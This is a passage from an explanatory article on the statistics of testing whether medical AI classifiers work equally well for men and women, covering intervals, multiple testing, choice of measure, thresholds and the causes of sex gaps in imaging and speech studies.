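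*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes this approach outside medicine, in a test of whether a speech detector is equally accurate for male and female speakers. The detector passed only if the whole 99% interval for the difference in accuracy fell within 2 points either way. The developers warned that even two random halves of 1,280 recordings each can fail such a test by chance. The paper treats passing as proof that no group effect exists, but passing shows only that any effect is smaller than 2 points.

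### Testing the gap itself

Many researchers test each sex separately and compare the conclusions, which can be misleading. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.65 in men, with an interval of 0.55–0.75, and 0.62 in women, with an interval of 0.49–0.75. The difference is only 0.03, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.19, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether performance differs by sex. A developer might still conclude that the tool works only in men, because the men's result is significantly better than chance (0.5) and the women's is not.

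The same mistake can also hide a real difference. If the AUC were 0.90 in men and 0.70 in women, with narrow confidence intervals, both would be significantly better than chance, and a developer could report that the classifier works in both sexes even though it works much better in men.

This common error is called the "difference in sex-specific significance". *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex. In 115 of them, researchers ran no test that could support the claim, and in 111 of those 115, they tested females and males separately and treated the different p-values as a sex difference. An earlier survey, *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, found that researchers tested the difference directly only 29% of the time.

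Some researchers may have learned from training courses to compare the sexes incorrectly. According to *Training in the implementation of sex and gender research policies*, online courses from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research and a project called LIBRA teach that researchers should always analyse the sexes separately, and quizzes in the Canadian course mark separate analysis as the correct way to compare them. Separate results are still worth publishing, as the SAGER guidelines recommend, but comparing the sexes requires a test of the difference between them and a confidence interval for that difference.

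The confidence intervals for men and women can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero, so checking for overlap is not a substitute for calculating that interval. With 600 diseased patients of each sex and sensitivities of 85% and 80%, the separate intervals are about 82–88% and 77–83%, which overlap, but the interval for the difference is 0.7 to 9.3 percentage points.

### Intervals when there are only a few patients

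The interval in the speech example uses a simple formula that works reasonably well with 20 errors among 101 people but can fail completely in smaller groups. If a classifier detects the disease in all seven women who have it in a test set, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that seven women are enough to determine the sensitivity exactly.

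The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every possible true sensitivity that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result, with the standard error calculated from that possible value instead of the observed one. For seven out of seven, the interval is 65–100%. The intervals given earlier for five and three out of seven are also Wilson intervals.

Newcombe's method extends this to the gap between two groups by combining their Wilson intervals. For the Parkinson's speech test, the Wilson intervals for the error rate are 8–29% in men and 14–35% in women. Combining them gives an interval for the gap that runs from 9 points in women's favour to 22 points in men's favour. The simple formula gives almost the same interval, as expected with groups of this size.

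The AUC has no such simple formula, so researchers often use the bootstrap. A program draws a new sample of patients from the test set at random, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and computes the AUC. It repeats this 1,000 times or more and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The method treats the test set as a miniature of the whole population, and a handful of patients is a poor miniature:

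- A resample may contain no diseased patients, which leaves the AUC undefined. In a group of 20 patients with two diseased, this happens in about one resample in eight. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) skips such resamples. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a set of free software tools for this kind of analysis, instead draw diseased and healthy patients separately when a group is small.
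- If every diseased patient in a small group happens to score above every healthy one, the AUC is 1 in every resample. The interval then has no width at all.
- Intervals can be too narrow even when nothing obvious goes wrong. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, checked bootstrap intervals for many small patient groups against the true values from a much larger dataset. The intervals missed the truth considerably more often than they should have.

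Herlihy and colleagues got confidence intervals with accurate coverage by estimating random variation from all the groups together, assuming it depends only on a group's size. For the AUC, Sutariya and Petersen use DeLong's method, a standard formula, but switch to Newcombe's method for groups of 50 or fewer and for perfect scores, where DeLong's intervals are very unreliable.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. A program shuffles the labels "man" and "woman" among the test patients many times and records the gap after each shuffle. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the Parkinson's test, nearly half of all shuffles would produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

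Shuffling assumes that men and women are alike in every respect, including how common the disease is and how widely the scores vary. If they differ in either, the test can show a significant gap in AUC even when the true AUCs are equal. Sutariya and Petersen therefore divide each gap by its standard error before comparing it with the gaps from shuffled data, which largely corrects the problem in large samples.

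No version of the test can compensate for having too few patients. In simulations with 500 people, *FairTree* (2026) found that a permutation test had low power whether the smaller group had 50 people or 250. Another method, which looks for a systematic shift in errors between groups, kept high power even when the smaller group was a fifth of the sample, so the choice of test can matter as well as the number of patients.

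### Testing many groups at once

Larrazabal and colleagues' X-ray classifier scores 14 conditions, so comparing men with women on each one takes 14 tests. If the classifier worked equally well for both sexes and the tests were independent, there would still be a 51% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. The Holm–Bonferroni version is less strict. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. Bonferroni compares all four with 0.0125, so only the smallest is significant. Holm compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. Here 0.010 and 0.015 are significant, and 0.030 is not.

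These corrections reduce false alarms but make a study more likely to miss a real gap. With a Bonferroni correction for 14 conditions, the study from the earlier calculation would need about 1,600 diseased patients of each sex per condition to detect the 5-point gap, up from 900. When a developer reports that "no difference remained significant after correction," the correction has made any real gap harder to detect.

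Claiming that the classifier performs equivalently in men and women for all 14 conditions requires every condition to pass its own equivalence test. No correction for multiple testing is needed, because the claim can't be made if any test fails. But if each test had an 80% chance of passing and the tests were independent, all 14 would pass only about 4% of the time.

The number of tests grows quickly when researchers combine sex with age, race or type of scanner. Sutariya and Petersen limit the number by comparing each subgroup once, with patients who differ on every characteristic that defines it. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, but a gap between those groups could come from sex, age or both.

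### More runs and more recordings are not more patients

Training a neural network involves chance, for instance in its random starting numbers, so two networks trained on the same data give slightly different results. Researchers often train several and report the average, and training more of them reduces the effect of chance in training. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate this variation from the variation that comes from the choice of test cases, which only more test cases can reduce.

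Developers usually test every training run on the same test set. Suppose that set includes seven diseased women and a developer trains 100 networks, most of which detect the same five. The average sensitivity will be close to 71%, with a very narrow interval across runs. That interval describes how the training method performs on these seven women, while the interval for sensitivity among women in general is still about 36–92%.

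Showing equal performance is harder for men and women than for two classifiers tested on the same patients. An unusually difficult set of patients tends to lower both classifiers' scores, so much of the effect cancels out when the scores are subtracted. This doesn't happen with men and women because they are different patients. The number of training runs also matters if a developer claims that a training method, rather than one finished network, serves both sexes equally. For two training methods whose AUCs differed by less than 0.006, Knopov and Shvai calculated that two runs of each had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence within 0.01. Even if the methods were truly identical, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs of each.

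Several recordings of the same person cause a similar problem. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a study of speech recognition errors with 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When they treated every clip as independent, race and gender in combination seemed to have an effect beyond their separate effects. When they first averaged the results for each speaker, the evidence for that extra effect disappeared.

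The 4,282 clips carry about as much information as 330 independent ones, according to a standard formula that assumes about 41 clips per speaker and a correlation of 0.3 between clips from the same speaker. Voice studies that count recordings instead of speakers can therefore look many times larger than they are. The same applies to X-ray collections with several images of each patient.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

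If a test set has few women over 80, results for younger women and for men over 80 may help estimate how the classifier performs on women over 80. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. In a sample of 5,000 patients from the diabetes data that Herlihy and colleagues used, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and only six are Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity have fewer than 25 patients.

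*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) fits a statistical model to the classifier's scores. The model describes how scores vary with the patient's true diagnosis, sex, age and other characteristics, often as a bell curve whose centre depends on each of these. The method then simulates many scores for the small group and computes the AUC from them. The paper tested this on samples from a simulated population of five million, where the true AUCs were known, and on samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. In both tests, its estimates were generally more accurate than the ordinary ones, and the improvement was largest for the smallest groups.

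The gain depends on the model being roughly right. When the simulated scores depended on particular combinations of characteristics and the model ignored combinations, its AUC estimates were much worse than the ordinary ones. Miller and colleagues recommend testing the model on patients left out of the fitting, and using ordinary estimates if it predicts their scores less well than a simple curve fitted to the group's own data. They found that the method's intervals were slightly too narrow, but in later tests by Herlihy and colleagues, the intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

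Herlihy and colleagues work with the results instead of the scores. They compute sensitivity, or another measure, for every group, then fit a regression that explains those results by gender, age, race and a separate term for each exact combination. A penalty limits unnecessary terms in the regression. With no penalty, the regression returns the original results, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same value. The researchers choose the penalty in between that best predicts data left out of the fitting. Their estimates were substantially more accurate than ordinary estimates, and their intervals were up to 20% narrower without losing accuracy.

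All of these methods pull unusual results towards the rest. The effect is easiest to see in empirical Bayes, a simpler related method. Suppose sensitivity averages 80% and typically varies by 5 points between groups. In a group of 25 diseased women over 80, the classifier catches 60%, with a standard error of 8 points. Empirical Bayes gives the group's own result a weight of 5² / (5² + 8²), or 28%, and the average the remaining 72%, so it estimates 74%. With 400 such women and the same 60% result, the standard error would be 2 points, the weight 86%, and the estimate 63%.

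The 74% estimate is better if the low figure was due to chance, but it hides most of the failure if the tool really does fail older women. The method assumes that groups usually perform alike, so a developer who cites its estimates as evidence that they do is partly reporting that assumption. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that sharing information makes the groups' estimates depend on each other, which complicates estimating the gap between them.

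Methods that borrow information across groups also help little when the only groups are men and women. A data-driven method has to estimate how much groups usually differ, and two groups provide only one difference. The James–Stein estimator, which Herlihy and colleagues also tested, pulls results together only when there are at least four groups. These methods are therefore more useful for comparing women of different ages or races than for deciding whether a classifier works equally well for men and women.

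Better estimates still do not always show whether performance is equal. Herlihy and colleagues applied their method to the diabetes data and detected no variation between groups in the share of missed cases. They said explicitly that this did not show equal performance, because the samples were too small to be conclusive.

### What public heart scans can support

Public datasets are the obvious place to look for more patients. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined six open collections of echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. The largest have thousands of men and women. EchoNet-Dynamic, for example, has 5,145 men and 4,885 women. Another, CAMUS, reports no demographic information.

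Only TMED-2, from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, has expert labels for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. It has 599 labelled scans, 254 of women, 338 of men and 7 with no sex recorded. Feeney and colleagues used it to test two published classifiers, SAMIL and PanEcho. They retrained SAMIL on TMED-2, while PanEcho's developers had trained it on scans from Yale. They used the dataset's three standard test sets of about 120 scans each and averaged the results.

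| Classifier | AUC in women | AUC in men |
|---|---|---|
| SAMIL | 0.98 (0.89–1.00) | 0.93 (0.80–0.99) |
| PanEcho | 0.97 (0.81–1.00) | 0.91 (0.77–0.98) |

Both classifiers did better in women, who supplied fewer scans, but neither gap was significant. The results also varied between test sets. On a harder task, sorting scans into three grades of severity, SAMIL's accuracy (averaged over the grades) was 29 points higher in women on one test set and 4 points higher in men on another.

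TMED-2 has few healthy patients because it comes from a major heart centre, where most people scanned have the disease. Only 51 of the women's scans and 76 of the men's show no stenosis, so a test set would have roughly 10 healthy women and 15 healthy men. An AUC compares diseased patients with healthy ones, so it can't be precise when there are few of either.

The paper's appendix reports PanEcho's results on the training portions of TMED-2, which can serve as extra test data because PanEcho was not trained on any TMED-2 scans. Each portion has about 150 scans of women and 200 of men. PanEcho's average AUC on them was 0.87 in women and 0.88 in men, so the 0.06 advantage for women in the smaller test sets was probably mostly chance.

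Even the whole dataset is too small to show that sensitivity or specificity differs by less than 5 percentage points between men and women. If a classifier had a sensitivity of exactly 85% in both sexes, measured on 203 diseased scans of women and 262 of men, the 90% interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 5.5 points. If specificity were exactly 90% in both, the interval for that difference would be about plus or minus 9 points.

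MIMIC-IV-ECHO, from Boston, has 2,178 men and 2,401 women but no diagnostic labels. Feeney and colleagues note that researchers could derive labels from the patients' hospital records, though these would have the same kinds of error as other labels taken from records. If 10% of the patients had the disease, the smallest sensitivity gap researchers could reliably detect would be about 10 points. That is smaller than the specificity gap they could detect with TMED-2, but still twice the 5-point margin.

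Feeney and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that either classifier is valid for each sex. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling a subgroup that is too small to test "unresolved", and publishing its size, the raw gap, the confidence interval and the smallest gap the study could have detected. If there is reason to suspect harm in such a group, it suggests examining how the model reaches its decisions and which features it uses.

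## How the choice of measure creates or hides a difference

Even with thousands of patients of each sex, an evaluation can support opposite conclusions depending on which measure the developer reports. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, in women and men alike, and that 10% of the women and 40% of the men have the disease. Among 1,000 women, it flags 80 of the 100 who are sick and 90 of the 900 who are healthy, so 47% of the women it flags are sick. Among 1,000 men, it flags 320 of the 400 who are sick and 60 of the 600 who are healthy, so 84% of the men it flags are sick.

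| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 86% |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who are sick) | 47% | 84% |
| Share of cleared patients who are healthy | 98% | 87% |
| F1 (an average of precision and sensitivity that stays near the lower one) | 0.59 | 0.82 |

A developer could truthfully report that the tool works equally well in both sexes, slightly better in women, or far better in men.

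### Measures that move with the base rate

The low precision in women matters to a doctor because more than half of the flagged women are healthy. But precision is low because the disease is rare in women. To raise women's precision to 84% at the same sensitivity, the classifier would have to clear 98.3% of healthy women, compared with 90% of healthy men.

The same thing happens in real data. *Introducing FREMML* describes separate models for predicting bone fractures in men and women. The men's model had slightly higher sensitivity (63% against 62%) and specificity (76% against 72%), but only 1.5% of its positive predictions were correct, compared with 2.7% for the women's model. Those figures imply that about 1.2% of the women and 0.6% of the men had a fracture.

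The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines precision at every threshold, also depends on the base rate. A classifier that scores patients at random has an AUC of 0.5 in both sexes, but its AUPRC equals the base rate, which in the example is 0.10 in women and 0.40 in men. Many researchers recommend AUPRC for rare diseases, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this and show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour the group with more disease. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made small random changes to the scores, keeping the best of 15 versions each time. Choosing by AUC improved both groups, while choosing by AUPRC lowered the AUC of the low-prevalence group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates and matched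 the theory where the rates differed more.

Sutariya and Petersen include a rescaled version of precision in their toolbox:

precision gain = (precision − base rate) / ((1 − base rate) × precision)

In the example, the rescaled precision is 0.875 for both sexes. The full rescaled curve also uses a rescaled sensitivity, which still differs (0.97 in women and 0.83 in men), so the area under the curve can change with the base rate. However, a random classifier no longer looks better in the sex with more disease.

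Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend on the base rate, but they can change with things that often accompany a difference in base rate, such as more advanced disease in one sex.

### A measure that moves with group size

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match patients' real risks. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, a researcher sorts patients into bins by score, finds the absolute difference between the average score and the share of sick patients in each bin, and averages those differences.

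Calibration error ignores the sign of each bin's error, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose everyone in a bin has a score of 50%, and the score is exactly right. The share who are sick will typically differ from 50% by 1.3 percentage points if the bin has 1,000 patients, and by 12.3 points if it has ten. The smaller group therefore looks worse calibrated even when its scores are just as good.

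In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) studied photographs of skin lesions from a collection with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. Calibration seemed worse for dark-skinned patients, but the difference disappeared when the researchers cut the larger group to the size of the smaller one. Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect, so they repeated the test on simulated scores whose true calibration they knew. The measured calibration error still rose as the sample shrank, most noticeably when the scores were well calibrated.

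*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) recommends using either a measure without this bias or test groups of equal size. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), Petersen, Ganz and colleagues developed a corrected measure that depends much less on sample size. The choice of bins also affects the result, so Roy and colleagues calculate the usual error with two kinds of bins and report whether the results agree. The bias is small in most X-ray collections because they have similar numbers of men and women. It would matter more in a test like the rheumatoid arthritis study, which had 29 men and 117 women.

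### One threshold, two sets of error rates

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. Suppose healthy men score 40 on average and sick men 60, women in each group score 5 points lower, and scores in all four groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The AUC is then 0.92 in both sexes. With a threshold of 50, however, sensitivity is 84% in men and 69% in women, while specificity is 84% in men and 93% in women. The classifier ranks patients equally well within each sex, but because women score lower, the shared threshold misses more sick women and wrongly flags fewer healthy ones.

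Sutariya and Petersen give two examples of measures disagreeing. The first is a network that identifies malignant skin lesions in ISIC 2020, a public image collection. Its accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, mostly in line with their base rates, but no difference in AUC was significant.

The second is a network that reads chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For the label "no finding", specificity differed significantly between racial groups but AUC did not. Lower specificity on this label means the network labels a larger share of ill patients as healthy. The curves of sensitivity against false positive rate were similar for Black and White patients, but the shared threshold put the two groups at different points along them. The test set had only about 35 X-rays with no finding per racial group, so a gap in specificity was much easier to detect than one in AUC.

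*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* found that networks missed disease more often in several groups, including women, and the network reproduced this result. In the NIH collection, however, disease was missed more often in men.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested whether this pattern is general. They trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of public image networks, set one threshold for each classifier, and compared men and women in five chest X-ray collections. AUC differed significantly by sex only in PadChest, in 8 of 54 classifiers. Seven of those eight detect an enlarged heart and had a higher AUC in women. The false alarm rate differed significantly by sex in at least some classifiers in four of the five collections, including 93 of 117 in MIMIC-CXR and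 46 of 54 in PadChest.

In MIMIC-CXR, the sex with fewer false alarms also had more missed cases in 102 of 117 classifiers, compared with about 59 if the two were unrelated. A shift in scores between the sexes would produce this pattern. The 117 results are not independent, because the classifiers share test patients. The study could also have missed small differences in AUC, typically those below about 0.035. Rafferty and Rajan found a gap of about that size, 0.032, in the NIH collection, so these results do not show that the networks rank men and women equally well.

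### A correction that narrowed one gap and widened another

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, tried to remove a sex difference from a network that detects pneumonia. Men supplied 57% of the training X-rays. The test set had 250 men and 250 women with pneumonia and the same numbers without it. The same threshold was used for both sexes.

The original network had an AUC of 0.882 in men and 0.837 in women. The researchers retrained it using batches with equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia, and added a second output layer to reduce the information about sex in the network's features. The AUC gap fell from 0.045 to 0.026. The gap in specificity fell from 7.3 to 2.5 percentage points, but the gap in sensitivity grew from 2.0 to 5.6 points.

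| Patients in the test set | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged | 205 | 200 | 215 | 201 |
| Pneumonia, missed | 45 | 50 | 35 | 49 |
| No pneumonia, false alarm | 55 | 73 | 63 | 69 |

The counts show that the correction did not harm women, since the network made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in them. The sensitivity gap widened because the network correctly flagged ten more men but only one more woman. The gap in false alarms shrank from 18 patients to 6, but two-thirds of that change came from extra false alarms in men.

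Roy and colleagues use the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and in false alarms. By that measure, the pneumonia network improved from 7.3 to 5.6 points. A developer could therefore call the same correction a success or a failure, depending on the measure.

The gap may also have widened by chance. With 250 sick patients of each sex, a study can reliably detect only sensitivity gaps of about 10 points or more, and the 95% interval for the new gap runs from −0.6 to 12.2 points. Haupt and colleagues also lowered the threshold from 0.462 to 0.425 after retraining, so some of the change may come from the threshold rather than the features.

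They also tested the two changes separately. Balancing the batches alone reduced the AUC gap to 0.027, and discouraging sex information alone reduced it to 0.003. The combination had the highest overall AUC, so even a developer who considered only AUC would have to choose between that and the smallest gap.

### Separate thresholds for men and women

In the example where women score 5 points lower, lowering their threshold from 50 to 45 raises their sensitivity to 84% and makes both error rates equal to men's. This requires no retraining and does not change the results for men. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test whether separate thresholds work. The troponin test already has separate thresholds for men and women.

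But lower risk scores in women can be correct. Suppose 750 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women have an 80% risk of disease, and everyone else has a 20% risk. A classifier that gives everyone their true risk has an AUC of 0.75 in both sexes. If it flags everyone with a risk above 50%, its sensitivity is 92% in men and 57% in women. To raise women's sensitivity to 92%, a hospital would have to flag about four in five of the women at 20% risk while flagging no men at the same risk.

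*designing equitable algorithms* treats calibration as a fairness principle because, when a score corresponds to the same risk in each group, one threshold treats patients at similar risk alike. A developer who finds unequal error rates should therefore check calibration in each sex before moving a threshold. If a woman who scores 45 has the same risk as a man who scores 50, the scores are miscalibrated, and adding 5 points to every woman's score has the same effect as lowering the women's threshold by 5.

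If the scores are right, separate thresholds for men and women need another justification, such as a treatment that helps one sex more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) allow for this in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* by letting the treatment effect and the best threshold vary between groups.

Choosing a separate threshold for each sex also means basing each choice on fewer patients, and the usual method does not aim for equal sensitivity. It picks the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, the men's model at its optimal threshold caught 76% of men with the disease and cleared 94% of those without it. A different model for both sexes caught 86% and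 cleared 72%. The 95% interval for the men's sensitivity runs from 62% to 89%, so the true figure could be higher or lower than the pooled one. The fracture study used Youden's index to set thresholds of 0.45 for women and 0.48 for men, but its single model for everyone performed better than the two separate ones.

### Choosing the measure before the test

The right threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues start from a standard result. If treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the best threshold is a risk of 10%, the point at which the expected good and harm are equal. They use 15% for a diabetes prevention programme and 1.5% for lung cancer scans. The benefit of a classifier with threshold *t* is then:

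net benefit = (patients correctly flagged − false alarms × *t* / (1 − *t*)) / all patients

This lets us judge the pneumonia correction separately for each sex. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia and the error rates match those in the test. Per 1,000 women, the corrected network would catch slightly more cases and raise about 14 fewer false alarms, so it is better however the two errors are weighted. Per 1,000 men, it would catch four more cases but raise about 29 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing a case is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true in an emergency department that uses the tool to decide whom a doctor sees first. It is less likely if every flag leads to antibiotics.

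A smaller gap is a poor goal by itself, because it can come from worse care. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared their diabetes model with a policy of sending a random 5% of people to the prevention programme. The random policy narrowed the gap between Asian and white people by harming both groups with false positives.

The measure should therefore follow from how a hospital will use the tool:

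| Use | Main harm | What to compare between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out a disease | Missed cases | Sensitivity at the chosen threshold, and the share of cleared patients who are sick |
| Triggering a scan or treatment | False alarms | Specificity and precision at the chosen threshold |
| Showing a risk to a doctor | Misleading risks | Calibration, with a measure that does not depend on group size |
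| Ordering a waiting list | One sex waiting too long | Each sex's share of the patients seen first and of the sick patients |

AUC within each sex is not enough to check a waiting list. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues show that a well-calibrated classifier with equal AUCs can still select too few patients from one group. In the example with known risks, men are 65% of the sick patients but 75% of those above the threshold.

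*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed many measures for medical AI. A developer who calculates enough of them can usually find one on which the classifier seems to work equally well for men and women. To prevent this, the developer should fix the measure, the threshold and the acceptable gap before seeing the test results. Publishing the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for each sex would also let others calculate every measure that uses the threshold, but checking the AUC or calibration requires the individual scores.

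## Whether a difference comes from the training data or from the patients

When a gap between men and women remains after a developer has chosen a measure, most researchers first look for the cause in the training data. Larrazabal and colleagues found that networks trained mostly on one sex do worse on the other, which suggests that training on equal numbers of images from men and women will close the gap. Several studies of brain scans, X-rays, voices and blood tests do not fit this pattern.

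### Alzheimer's scans with equal numbers of men and women

Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, trained a neural network to tell people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, using scans from the public ADNI study. They sorted participants by diagnosis and by age in five-year bands, then dropped people at random until each band had as many men as women. This left 63 men and 63 women with Alzheimer's, and 153 healthy people of each sex. It also removed any link between sex and diagnosis, which is the link that Achara and colleagues later created on purpose to produce a shortcut. The researchers divided these people into training and test groups in ten different ways and trained five networks on each division. The averages were:

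| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| Balanced accuracy (the average of the two) | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| AUC | 0.950 | 0.862 |

A shortage of men in training could not explain these results, so Klingenberg and colleagues checked other causes. At any given rate of false alarms, the network caught a smaller share of the men with Alzheimer's than of the women with the disease, so a poorly chosen threshold was not the reason. The women's disease was not more advanced either. Two of three cognitive tests showed no significant difference in severity. On the third, the men with Alzheimer's did slightly worse in six of the ten divisions, which should have made them easier to detect.

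The researchers also made heatmaps, which estimate how much each point in a scan contributed to the result. The network relied on much the same brain regions in both sexes, but the importance of each region varied 10 to 30% more among men than among women. This may mean that Alzheimer's takes more varied forms in men, as some earlier research suggests. It could also be a side effect if the network's predictions are less certain in men for some other reason.

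Klingenberg and colleagues did not test two other possible explanations, both of which concern the patients. Men seem to tolerate more Alzheimer's damage before they show symptoms, so the scans of men labeled healthy may look more like those of patients. Men are also more prone to disease of the brain's blood vessels, which could have added another kind of dementia to the male group.

The p-value of 0.0000024 overstates the evidence for the gap, because it was calculated as if 50 networks tested on overlapping groups of patients were independent. Counting each person once gives a rough 95% interval of about 1 to 17 points for the gap in balanced accuracy. Dsouza and colleagues also used ADNI, and their classifier trained on both sexes had a slightly higher AUC in men. If Alzheimer's were simply easier to see in women's brains, their classifier should have done better on women too.

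### Better results for men from training on women

If the classifier did worse on men for lack of data, training it on fewer men should make its results for men even worse. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, also with ADNI scans. They built training sets of 379 people in which women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and kept the share with Alzheimer's at 34%. They compared two models. One was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. Its four inputs were age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, two regions that shrink in Alzheimer's. The other was a neural network that used the whole scan.

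The sex mix of the training data had no significant effect on the logistic regression, which did slightly better on women at every mix. The neural network generally improved for both sexes as the share of women rose, even though it was then trained on fewer men.

After correction for multiple tests, only three of the network's eight trends were significant. All three came from the harder task of predicting which people with mild cognitive problems would develop Alzheimer's within five years, and none came from telling patients from healthy people. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that each sex needs its own share of the data than for the idea that women make better training examples.

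Petersen and colleagues suggest that the disease differs between men and women in a way that makes women's scans more useful for training, but they did not test this. If they are right, the training data and the patients both contribute to the result. The logistic regression may have been stable because people chose its features from medical knowledge, whereas the network had to learn its features from the patients in its training data. The logistic regression was also more accurate overall.

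### Parkinson's in the voice

Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues (2026), in *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech*, also found a gap in data with equal numbers of men and women, with and without the disease. Their models classified recordings of people holding the vowel "aaah". In the largest dataset, with 690 samples recorded on phones, their best speech model had an F1 of 83% in women and 54% in men, but the men were on average seven years younger than the women. In a subset of 452 samples matched for age, the F1 was 61% in women and 52% in men. In a subset of 100, the model did no better than chance for either sex.

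Akhaddar and colleagues give the amount of data as one reason the gap changed. But the largest dataset differed from the matched one in both size and age mix, so age could also explain much of the drop from 29 points to 9. The five earlier individual studies that the paper lists don't settle the question either, since three detected Parkinson's better in women and two in men.

### Opposite gaps in two X-ray collections

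Anatomy is an obvious explanation for the gap on chest X-rays. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* notes that breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, which makes women's X-rays harder to read even for radiologists. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this causes the gap in classifiers.

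They trained separate networks for each condition on the NIH and CheXpert collections, with 0, 50 or 100% women in the training set. Some patients had as many as 184 X-rays, so the researchers used one per patient, choosing an image labelled with the disease if there was one. The sex mix influenced results for some conditions, as in Larrazabal and colleagues' work, but it often did not explain the gap between men and women. For a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), networks tested on the NIH collection did better on men even when they had trained only on women. In CheXpert, the gap was reversed.

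Breast tissue cannot be the main cause of both gaps, because anatomical differences between the sexes do not reverse from one hospital to another. Weng and colleagues also cropped the bottom two-fifths of every image to remove the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gaps remained. Cropping also removed part of the lungs, so this test isolates the effect of breast tissue less well than the comparison of collections does.

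They then tested each network on the collection it had not trained on. For a collapsed lung, large gaps between men and women appeared only on NIH images, whichever collection the network had trained on. The gaps therefore came mainly from the test images, and collecting more X-rays of women for training would not have removed them. The researchers concluded that something specific to each collection was responsible, but they could not identify it.

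### Finding the cause by grouping the errors

A developer can compare men with women because somebody recorded each patient's sex. Nobody may have recorded the thing that actually makes the classifier fail. Subgroup discovery, also called slice discovery, looks for such causes by grouping patients whose images look alike to a model and then finding the groups with the worst errors. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, applied it to the unexplained X-ray gaps:

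1. They ran the test images through the classifier and kept the features it computes just before its final layer.
2. They condensed these features to 128 numbers, using a small extra layer trained on the same diagnosis so that it kept what mattered to the classifier.
3. They sorted the images of diseased patients into clusters of similar images, and did the same for healthy patients.
4. They gave each cluster a Brier score, the average squared difference between the classifier's scores and the truth (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy). A diseased patient with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01, and one with a score of 0.3 adds 0.49.
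5. They looked for what set the best clusters apart from the worst.

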